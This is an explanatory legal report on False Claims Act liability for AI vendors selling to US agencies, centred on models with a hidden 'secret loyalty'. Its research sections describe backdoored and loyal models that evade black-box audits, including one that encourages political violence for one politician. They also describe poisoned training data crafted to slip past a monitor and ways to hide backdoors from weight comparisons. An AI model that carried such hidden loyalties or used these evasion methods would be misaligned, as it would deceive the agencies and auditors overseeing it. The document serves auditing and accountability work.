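# Contractual Attestations and False Claims Act Liability for Claims About AI Models Sold to the US Government

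## What does the False Claims Act punish, and how could it reach a hidden loyalty in an AI model?

The False Claims Act (FCA) is the main civil statute the US government uses against people and companies that defraud it. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Recent defendants include hospitals, road builders and importers, but the Act covers anyone who asks for federal money, including companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) models to federal agencies.

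These companies make promises about how they built, secured and tested their models. Some of these promises are attestations, which are signed statements that a fact about a product or practice is true. Contracts and statutes often call them certifications. In an unusual case, an attestation about a model could be false because someone inside the company secretly trained the model to serve a particular person or group. Researchers call this a secret loyalty. The Act doesn't mention AI, so a case about a secret loyalty would have to fit the same elements as a case about asphalt or hospital bills.

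### The elements of a claim

The U.S. Code's *False claims* section, 31 U.S.C. 3729, lists seven kinds of forbidden conduct, two of which are the most likely to apply to a vendor. The first is presenting "a false or fraudulent claim for payment or approval". The second is making or using a false record or statement "material to a false or fraudulent claim", which can cover a signed attestation that supports an invoice. People who conspire to do either are also liable. A plaintiff generally has to establish a claim, falsity, a guilty state of mind and materiality.

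A claim is "any request or demand" for money or property, under a contract or otherwise, so an ordinary invoice qualifies. A request that doesn't go to an agency, such as a subcontractor's bill to a prime contractor, also counts if the government supplies part of the money and the money serves a government program or interest. The Act also covers anyone who "causes" someone else to present a false claim. The law firm O'Melveny writes in *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) that an AI developer with no government contract of its own may therefore be liable if it sells to a contractor, knows that government requirements apply to its product, and the contractor's claims turn out false as a result.

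Congress defined "claim", "knowingly" and "material" but not "false". Courts have therefore developed several theories of falsity, and much of the litigation concerns them.

The Act applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", a state of mind lawyers call scienter. A person acts knowingly if they have actual knowledge that the information is false, or act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The plaintiff needs "no proof of specific intent to defraud", but an honest mistake, even a careless one, falls outside the Act. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, the test has depended on what the defendant actually believed, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). That test is awkward to apply when the defendant is a company and only a few of its employees know the truth.

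A false statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" payment or is capable of influencing it. A false safety result might meet that test, while a wrong date on a cover letter rarely would. The Supreme Court has told lower courts to apply the test strictly.

### Triple damages and a penalty for each claim

A defendant who loses pays three times the government's damages from the violation, a civil penalty for each false claim, and the costs of the suit. The statute sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. The adjusted range is $14,308 to $28,619 per claim for penalties assessed after July 3, 2025, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies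 to keep using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the adjustment.

The FCA penalizes each false claim, so the number of claims can matter as much as the fraud. The largest FCA judgment on record is against Janssen Products, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. A jury found it responsible for nearly 160,000 false claims through its unlawful promotion of two HIV drugs. The judge ordered $360 million in triple damages and $1.28 billion in penalties, or about $8,000 in penalties per claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). Janssen appealed. A software vendor that bills once a month presents only twelve claims a year, so its exposure depends almost entirely on how a court measures the government's loss.

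A court may reduce the multiple to as little as double damages if the company gives investigators everything it knows about the violation within 30 days of first obtaining the information, and cooperates fully. The reduction is unavailable if, when the company comes forward, a prosecution, suit or administrative action over the violation has already begun or the company already knows of an investigation.

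### How a claim can be false

The simplest kind of false claim is a bill for something the government never received. In January 2026, for example, a contractor agreed to pay about $3.5 million over allegations that it told idle workers to record full shifts and charged the Department of Energy for their time. A vendor whose AI model is alleged to have a secret loyalty would still have delivered a model and billed the agreed price, so its claim would have to be false because of something it said, or left out, about the model or about itself.

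The theory of express false certification covers a vendor that states it has met a requirement when it has not. For example, two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over Justice Department allegations that, for more than a decade, they had skipped required design tests for federally funded roads and sent in results copied from earlier submissions.

In April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in *United States ex rel. Lynn v. City of Detroit* that a promise of future compliance cannot be a false certification, as Gibson Dunn recounted. Detroit had signed yearly documents in which it "agrees to comply" with federal rules on transport for disabled passengers, but its performance reports allegedly used a 40-minute pickup window where the rules required 30. By that reasoning, "this model contains no unauthorized modifications" can be false when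 it is signed, but "we will keep this model free of unauthorized modifications" is a promise, and breaking it is ordinarily a matter for contract law.

Implied certification does not require a signed statement. Under this theory, a request for payment can mislead by omission if the vendor describes what it delivered but does not disclose that it breached an important requirement. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this theory in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), where a mental-health clinic had billed Medicaid for counseling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The clinic's claims made specific representations about the services, and leaving out the staff's lack of qualifications made those representations half-truths. The Court also said the Act should not be used to punish "garden-variety breaches of contract". For AI vendors, the theory would matter most where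 a contract requires an untampered model but does not require anyone to attest to it. An invoice that describes the product would be a stronger basis for such a case than one that gives only an amount and a contract number.

A claim can also be false because the vendor won the contract by fraud, which lawyers call fraud in the inducement. On this theory, the original lie makes every later invoice under the contract a false claim, even if the invoice itself is accurate. In June 2026 two contractors agreed to pay more than $3.6 million over allegations that one of them had falsely certified that it qualified for seven contracts the government had reserved for small businesses owned by disabled veterans. The allegations concerned who ran the company, not the quality of the work. The law is less settled on promissory fraud, in which a bidder makes a promise it never intends to keep. In *Lynn*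 the Sixth Circuit remarked that it had never endorsed that theory in an FCA case, so a vendor's exposure on this ground may depend on which court hears the suit.

How courts will apply this to AI is still uncertain. O'Melveny expects suits over vendors' statements about an AI system's capabilities, accuracy or limitations, made while bidding or in later certifications. Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, also expect such suits, but think most of the elements will be hard to prove. A vendor can argue that the government accepted the flaw, since agencies knowingly buy systems that make errors, or that the flaw emerged by itself in training and nobody knew of it. And because vendors retrain their models, the version the agency paid for may no longer exist when the case begins.

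A secret loyalty would weaken the first two arguments. No agency bargains for a model that secretly serves someone else, and a secret loyalty is by definition deliberate, although the person who put it there may not be the one whose knowledge counts against the company. Losing the old version of the model would hurt a loyalty case more than most, because the model itself may be the best evidence.

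### How a qui tam suit runs

The Attorney General can sue under the Act directly, but many cases begin as qui tam suits, in which a private person, often an employee, sues in the government's name for a share of the recovery. This person, called the relator, files the complaint under seal, hidden from the public and the defendant, and gives the government a written disclosure of substantially all the material evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and the government can ask the court to extend it. The Justice Department can then join the suit and take primary responsibility for it, with the relator remaining a party. It can also decline, in which case the relator may proceed alone, though the government can still join later if it shows good cause (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Or it can move to dismiss the case, even over the relator's objection, if the relator has had notice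 and an opportunity for a hearing. The department says it joins fewer than 25% of qui tam suits. A relator who wins alone receives at most 30% of the recovery, and the cap is lower if the government joins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*.

Relators filed nearly 1,300 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2025, up from roughly 980 the year before. Much of the growth comes from data miners, who search public government data for signs of fraud. According to Justice Department figures cited in Gibson Dunn's update, they have filed more than 45% of all qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024. Data mining would do little to uncover a secret loyalty, because billing records would look normal and the evidence would be in training data and internal messages. The most likely relator is therefore an employee who saw some of that evidence.

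The qui tam provisions face constitutional challenges. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument that they violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed. It sent two other arguments, about the president's executive power, back to the trial court, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Similar challenges were then pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. If one of them succeeds, the government would have to find and bring these cases itself.

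### Secret loyalties, backdoors and political bias

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The paper calls the favored actor the principal, who could be a government, a company, an executive of an AI developer, or anyone else with the means to corrupt a model.

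The definition excludes preferences that the developer publishes and preferences that nobody intended. Intent is hard to check from the outside, because an accidental preference can look the same as a deliberate loyalty. In July 2025, for example, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

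*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as a model's freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise its behavior. It ranks three ways of making a model work for an attacker and places secret loyalties at the top.

The lowest level is systematic ideological bias, as in a model that favors the Chinese Communist Party's positions on every topic. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying because it is relatively easy to find. The bias appears everywhere, so evaluators only need to ask the model repeatedly about politics, although they may then disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

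A basic backdoor is a hidden behavior that a specific trigger switches on. For example, a coding model might write sound code until it recognizes a US government project, then insert subtle security flaws. Testers won't see this behavior unless they happen to use the trigger.

The top level is the sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model needs no trigger and works toward the attacker's ends across many different situations. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the builder of a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the behavior during training, while the builder of a loyalty supplies only a goal, to advance the interests of X. The model then works out which actions would serve X and whether acting is worth the risk of detection.

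Sources draw the boundary in different places. A model could become loyal only after it receives a password, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* counts such narrow cases as loyalties, while Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that need no trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already built the narrow kind in the laboratory. They gave Qwen-2.5 models, whose weights anyone can download, a tendency to favor a principal under particular conditions. Auditors who had a realistic amount of information, and who could question the models but not look inside them, failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure. It is an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind, which needs no trigger, with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the necessary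 awareness and independence but might acquire them in the near future.

### What agencies have at stake

The government already depends on these products. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, and by March 2026 O'Melveny put federal spending on AI at close to $10 billion. Frontier models also serve military personnel on classified networks and support targeting, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. A disloyal model in those roles could slant an intelligence briefing or weaken the code that protects a network. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how disloyal systems could also pass their loyalty on to successors until one is deployed in the military.

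Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely. But insiders have an advantage, because the data developers use in the later stages of training is mostly private, and poisoning it generally requires inside access. Executives can also override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. Criminal law may not fit such insiders well. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no case that tested whether the main federal hacking statute covers employees who corrupt a model through access they legitimately hold. The FCA avoids that difficulty because liability depends on what the company told the government to get paid, not on whether the engineers were allowed to use the training system.

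### A fictional case

A vendor sells an AI model to a federal agency under a $60 million contract. The agency pays in 24 monthly invoices of $2.5 million each. Three of the vendor's engineers secretly train the model to be loyal to one person. A vice-president of the vendor signs an attestation that the model has no unauthorized modifications. The loyalty comes to light only after the agency has paid the last invoice.

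## What do AI vendors now promise the government?

The main federal contract clause on AI comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts. It mostly requires vendors to make an effort, report problems and let the government run tests. Published accounts of the clause describe no unqualified statement of fact about the model like the one the vice-president signed in the fictional case.

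This matters because FCA liability requires something false, and some promises can be false more easily than others. Suppose the vice-president could choose between three sentences. "Nobody has modified this model without authorization" is a statement of fact that is true or false on the day of signing, and a training log might show which. "We use reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized modifications" is a statement about effort, and a vendor with access controls and code review could sign it truthfully while three of its engineers were evading both. "This model will never favor anyone over its users" is a forecast, which under *Lynn* cannot be a false certification.

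A contractual duty to make efforts is also a promise about the future, so it isn't false when the vendor agrees to it. A plaintiff would have to find a later statement in which the vendor claimed to have made the efforts, or else rely on implied certification.

### When the GSA clause applies

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, a policy that contracting officers apply before formal rulemaking. Under the governing memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into its regulations. Contracting officers can add the new terms to existing contracts, but the two sides must exchange something of value for the change.

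The clause covers purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and of products in which an LLM is a material feature. It applies only if the LLM receives or produces government data. It does not apply when the contractor uses an LLM only on its own internal systems, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A company that uses a coding model to help write a federal payroll system would therefore usually make no promises about that model, even though a disloyal model could plant flaws in the system.

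The table lists the main promises, as described by the reporter K. Sophie Will (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), Zava (*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026), and Wiley.

| Promise | Who makes it | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Build the LLM to give accurate, objective answers to factual questions | Contractor | Effort ("reasonable efforts") |
| Vet and oversee subcontractors | Contractor | Effort ("best efforts") |
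| Attest to compliance | Subcontractor | Fact, where it describes what the subcontractor has done |
| Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Contractor | Future act, but the report itself states facts |
| Report a change that weakens safeguards within seven days | Contractor | Future act, but the report itself states facts |
| Let the government test the system | Contractor | Future act, with "best efforts" to supply the tools |
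| Document the deletion of government data when the contract ends | Contractor | Fact |

### Efforts to make the model accurate

The contractor "must use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the LLM must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The duty applies to prompts that ask for factual information or analysis, so it would clearly cover a model that slanted an intelligence briefing toward its principal. It might not cover a model that put subtle flaws into code, because a request for code is not obviously a request for information.

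Even for the slanted briefing, a bad answer alone would not show a breach. The plaintiff would have to show that the contractor's efforts fell short. The evidence would probably be the contractor's training records and evaluation reports, which could look excellent. In the fictional case, most of the staff may have worked hard on accuracy while three engineers trained the model to give inaccurate answers for one person's benefit. Whether the company made reasonable efforts then depends on whether the law treats the three engineers' acts as the company's own.

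The disclaimers in software companies' terms of service would do little to protect a contractor because, as Wiley notes, the GSA clause takes precedence over any conflicting commercial terms.

### Promises about other companies' models

The company that signs the federal contract often didn't build the model, so it can truthfully say very little about how the model was trained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed on behalf of firms that sell through GSA contracts, pointed out that most contractors neither own nor operate the underlying model.

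GSA responded by making the contractor responsible for checking. The contractor must use best efforts when it selects and oversees subcontractors, and must demonstrate compliance through subcontractor attestations, documented vetting and flowdowns (contract terms it passes on to its suppliers). A subcontractor's attestation is the part of the clause most like the vice-president's signed statement. If it describes what the subcontractor has already done, it can be false when signed. The subcontractor gives it to the contractor, not the government, but the FCA also covers people who cause someone else's false claim. The contractor might not be liable if it had no reason to doubt the attestation.

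But an attestation of compliance covers only the duties a firm has, and some developers may have none under the final clause. The clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that, among other things, "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". A developer that licenses its model to an integrator, which runs it on its own servers, may never handle that data and so would seem to fall outside the clause.

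Nvidia had argued for this approach over the summer, when its chief external affairs officer wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for preventing leaks, since only a company that holds data can leak it, but it is a poor fit for secret loyalties because the model's authors are best placed to implant one.

### Notices of violations and changes

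The contractor must tell the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours, a duty that could matter a great deal in an implied certification case. If the fictional vendor's managers learned of the loyalty after the tenth invoice, recognized it as a material violation and did not report it, the remaining 14 invoices, worth $35 million, would each omit a breach that the managers knew about and had a specific duty to report. Those invoices would be much easier to challenge than the first ten.

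In a separate notice, the contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change to the model that materially increases bias in its output, weakens its guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not an advance warning. If the compliance team never discovers a loyalty in the model, the contractor doesn't owe a notice about it. A carefully built loyalty might also leave the usual measures of bias and performance unchanged.

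When a contractor does send a notice, the notice must state as fact what changed, why, how the contractor evaluated the change and what negative effects it found. Suppose an update made the model less accurate, and one of the three engineers wrote in the notice that its purpose was to shorten the model's answers, when the real purpose was to instill the loyalty. That false statement would have a date and an identifiable author, and would probably be better evidence than anything the company said about its efforts.

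### Tests, logs and deletion records

The government may run automated tests on the LLM for safety, truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, as Will reported. These could include tests for secret loyalties. The government can also run its own benchmarks on the version of the system its users have, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 days for a minor one.

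A right to test doesn't require the vendor to predict the results, so a failed test would not by itself show that the vendor had said anything false. Tests of this kind may also miss the problem, because they only put questions to a running system. The unsuccessful auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment had the same limitation.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the contractor must supply a summary of the intermediate actions, information sources and routing decisions that the system records. A forged summary would be a false record. But GSA states in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so a vendor that supplies an accurate summary makes no claim about why the model acted as it did.

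At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it custom-built for the agency, and document the deletion in writing. The deletion record is a statement of fact that investigators could check against the contractor's servers and backups. The material to be deleted includes "fine-tuned model weights", the numbers that define a version of the model adapted for the agency. If the engineers had put the loyalty into that version, the contractor would have to destroy the best evidence of it unless the government told it otherwise in writing. In the fictional case, the loyalty comes to light only after the last payment, when the contractor may already have deleted the weights.

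The government can also suspend use of the LLM at any time, without proving that anyone lied. If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may owe decommissioning costs, which GSA capped at 25% of the affected order. If the fictional contract were placed as a single order, the cap would be $15 million.

### What GSA dropped from the drafts

GSA published two earlier versions, in March and June 2026. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI capabilities in general. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, it could have applied even to a coding assistant that a contractor used while performing the work. The draft also contained "unbiased AI principles". Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that a contractor could owe decommissioning costs if GSA terminated the contract because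 the contractor had not followed these principles.

The June draft was narrower in scope than the March draft but stricter in wording. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that "commercial efforts to ensure" a result became simply "ensure". Both wordings concern the future, but a plaintiff who sues over a broken promise to ensure something only has to show that it didn't happen. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to replace absolute terms such as "no security risk".

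The June draft would also have bound the model's developer. It had separate flowdown terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, which could reach companies not party to the main contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. GSA removed those roles from the final text, along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model. Loyalty to a single executive might not have counted as partisan or ideological, but unlike most of the surviving terms, the ban addressed what developers deliberately put into a model.

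Much of this made the clause more workable for honest vendors. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the near-disappearance of the unbiased AI principles and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "unsolicited ideological content", which remains in the testing provision, could mean very different things to different people. Vague terms are also a problem for FCA plaintiffs, who can hardly prove that a vendor knowingly misdescribed something without a definition.

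### What OMB told agencies to ask for

A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow its two unbiased AI principles. In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies how to carry out the order. One of the principles, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

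OMB's minimum list of documents for agencies to request from vendors includes an acceptable use policy and model, system or data cards, according to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*. The acceptable use policy, which the original developer usually writes, defines appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product. It mainly sets rules for customers, so little in it could be false.

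A model card is more useful to a plaintiff. Developers typically use it to describe how they trained and tested a model and what its limits are. These are statements of fact about the past and present. A card that described the training data but left out the examples the three engineers had used to instill the loyalty would be a half-truth. A reseller that passed the card on in good faith might lack the required state of mind, and the plaintiff would pursue the developer instead. A card that gave only a model's name, size and test scores would expose the developer less, because it would be hard to prove false.

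OMB also told agencies to state in their contracts that compliance with the principles is "material to contract eligibility and payment". Baker Botts warned that this phrase could trigger FCA liability for every non-compliant invoice, although a court would still decide whether a requirement was material. The clause covers only the principles, so it would apply more clearly to a model that lied about history to please whoever it was acting for than to one that answered every factual question correctly but leaked passwords.

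OMB advised agencies against demanding model weights, which vendors guard as their most valuable property. Without the weights, an agency can prompt a model but can't examine its internal workings or retrain it and observe the results, so it has to rely more on what the vendor chooses to write down.

### The missing statement about hidden loyalties

Wiley, Will and Zava together describe GSA's clause in detail, but none mentions a duty to state that a model has no secret loyalty, backdoor or unauthorized modification. GSA could not simply add one, because section 501.106 of its own acquisition rules, included in the text attached to Koses's memo, bars it from requiring a certification from a bidder or contractor unless 41 U.S.C. 1304 allows it. GSA's clause does not determine what a defense vendor must sign, because defense contracts follow separate rules on information and supply-chain security.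 The Pentagon revised those rules in July 2026 through DARS's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

If the fictional vendor had sold its model under the GSA clause alone, the vice-president probably would not have signed a statement about modifications. A relator would have to build the case from a model card that left out some of the training, a change notice that gave a false purpose, or invoices the company sent after its managers learned of the loyalty. If the card was vague, the company sent no notice, and its managers never learned of the loyalty, the relator would have to argue that the company had not made reasonable efforts to keep its model objective.

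## What can a vendor truthfully certify about how its model was trained?

A vendor can truthfully certify what it did, which tests it ran and what it knows. It cannot currently support the claim that the model has no hidden loyalty, which is the assurance an agency would most like to have, because no existing test could show that. A vendor might still volunteer that claim in a proposal or a model card, and Congress could authorize agencies to require it.

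The table gives four attestations that the vendor in the fictional case could sign.

| Attestation | Sample sentence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "From March 1 to June 30, only the 14 people in Annex A could change the model's training data or weights, and the attached log records every change." | A fifteenth person had access, or someone made a change that is missing from the log |
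| Test | "On July 10 we ran the 400 tests in Annex B on the version we are delivering. The model favored none of the 50 people and organizations listed there." | The vendor skipped tests, hid failures or tested another version |
| Knowledge | "After reasonable inquiry, we know of no hidden objective in the model." | Nobody inquired, or someone included in "we" knew of one |
| Absence | "The model has no hidden loyalty to any person or group." | The model has one, even if the signer had no idea |

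### Records of the training process

To support the process attestation, a vendor needs records that its own staff can't secretly change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every filter applied to the data, and a cryptographic signature on each checkpoint, or saved version of the model. The vendor would also record where each document came from, which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, and who approved the release. Finally, it would compute a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file, so that the agency can confirm that the model it received is the one in the records.

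These records have gaps. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to check them against until training stops. A full history would include the weights, the data batch and several other values at every step, which Banerjee and Aarne expect would create major storage bottlenecks. Repeating a training run usually doesn't produce an identical model, so an auditor can't simply rerun the training and compare the results. A vendor could honestly certify that it signed a checkpoint every six hours, but it would have much weaker grounds for certifying what happened between checkpoints.

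The process attestation can also be true of a disloyal model. The three engineers in the fictional case would probably be among the 14 people with access. If they added their data through the normal system and labeled it "tone improvements", the vendor's certification would still be true, because only authorized people changed the model and the log records every change, even though the label is a lie. If they went around the log instead, the attestation would be false. In the first case investigators would have a dated file with an engineer's name on it, and in the second they would have a mismatch between the log and the checkpoints. The process attestation would therefore be more useful to an agency in an investigation than as reassurance when it buys the model.

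### Tests that only question the model

A test attestation is true if the vendor ran the tests and reported the results accurately. Its value to the agency depends on whether the tests would have detected a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this.

Researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The models learned to encourage users toward extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one politician. The training data also included similar conversations in which the model refused because the user did not hold such views or the act would help a different politician. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without these refusals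 also acted for a different politician in 19 of 100 conversations, compared with at most 1 in 100 for the main models.

In conversations designed to trigger it, the loyalty appeared 70.0% of the time in the smallest and largest models and 69.5% of the time in the middle one. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time when the user did not hold the extreme views.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. They asked the model about its loyalty, supplied the opening words of its answer, supplied the opening of a private planning note, had it continue raw text, or let it write the user's side of the conversation. They collected 30 responses for each technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. When the auditor did not know which politician the model served, the detection rate was 0% across 1,350 responses from the three models,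 including the third of responses for which the auditor knew what conditions triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name but not the conditions, detection ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, did little better until it was given both the name and the conditions. It then produced the loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of runs. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs from the smallest model before any loyalty training, so a positive result means little without a clean model for comparison.

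The experiment is a limited guide to commercial products because the models are small by current standards, the audits used 20 or 30 attempts per condition, and the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those in the models' training. That inconsistency may have helped the loyalty escape detection.

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could instead check every plausible principal against every plausible condition. With 1,000 names, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take two million conversations. An agency worried about insiders could start with a much shorter list, such as the vendor's executives, major shareholders and everyone who had access to training. A test attestation that named those people would be more useful than one that reported a general "loyalty test".

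Questioning worked better in other experiments. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 hidden behaviors in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the planted behavior in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. The average across tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned the behavior from example conversations and then been strongly trained not to confess. These rates somewhat overstate the investigator's ability, because it started from the premise that there was something to find and could make ten guesses. Every model had a planted behavior, so the experiment could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report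 one in a clean model.

False accusations are a problem if the auditor simply asks the model. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with no planted objective falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, including to having a hidden objective. A model's admission is therefore weak evidence, and a vendor certifies almost nothing by attesting only that it asked the model and the model answered no.

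### Inspecting the training data

A vendor has the training data, which most outside testers lack, and Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined it. They trained three further models on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned, meaning planted to instill the loyalty. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset looked. Of the conversations given the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the 12.5% dataset, 3 of 5 in the 6.25% dataset and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% dataset.

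This is encouraging, because one correct hit would be enough to start an investigation, but the counts are tiny. A random sample of 100 conversations from the first dataset should contain about 12 poisoned ones, and more than half of those probably didn't receive the highest rating.

An attacker may also need far less poison. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that this number stayed roughly the same as the models grew. Banerjee and Aarne used this result to estimate how effective a filter would have to be. The 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens, or word fragments. If a filter catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still less than 0.0003% of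 a 100-trillion-token training set.

This figure probably understates the work needed to plant a loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's comparison, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. A vendor's filters might be more likely to catch a loyalty than a simple backdoor, at least while loyalties remain this hard to train.

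A determined insider could design training data to pass inspection. In an Anthropic stress test described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. An engineer who knows a vendor's screening tools would have a similar advantage.

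*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data can have little effect alone but create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting data. A vendor that tested each dataset separately could truthfully report finding each one harmless and still end up with a corrupted model. A useful attestation about data would therefore cover the complete final mix, name the screening tool and state what staff did with the examples it flagged.

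### Audits with access to the weights and data

Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings as well as its training data have found objectives that others missed. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, link this result to access. They write that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send the model prompts did not.

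Several newer methods compare a suspect model with the version it started from. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that two versions assign to the next word in ordinary text. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases, without anyone having to guess what to look for.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared the weights themselves and translated the differences into ranked lists of words. They tested this on backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model, including one that gave the model a negative view of a particular person. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method ranked a word naming the backdoor in the top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real auditor would have to notice it among unrelated words.

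An insider could also try to evade these methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that extra training to suppress a backdoor's traces in ordinary text hides it from comparisons of outputs, while certain changes to how the weights are arranged or trained hide it from comparisons of weights. None of their detection methods withstood both tactics. A vendor that ran both kinds of comparison would at least force an insider to evade both at once.

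All of these comparisons need a starting version that is known to be clean. If the engineers corrupted the model before the vendor saved its reference copy, both versions would have the loyalty and the comparison could miss it. The auditor may also need to know how the vendor trained the model. *SilentCall* (2026) found that poisoned models had moved further from their starting point than benign ones, but it could show this only by using benign models trained with the same recipe. All training moves the weights, so the distance means little unless the auditor knows how far honest training would have moved them. The records behind a process attestation would supply both the clean copy and the recipe.

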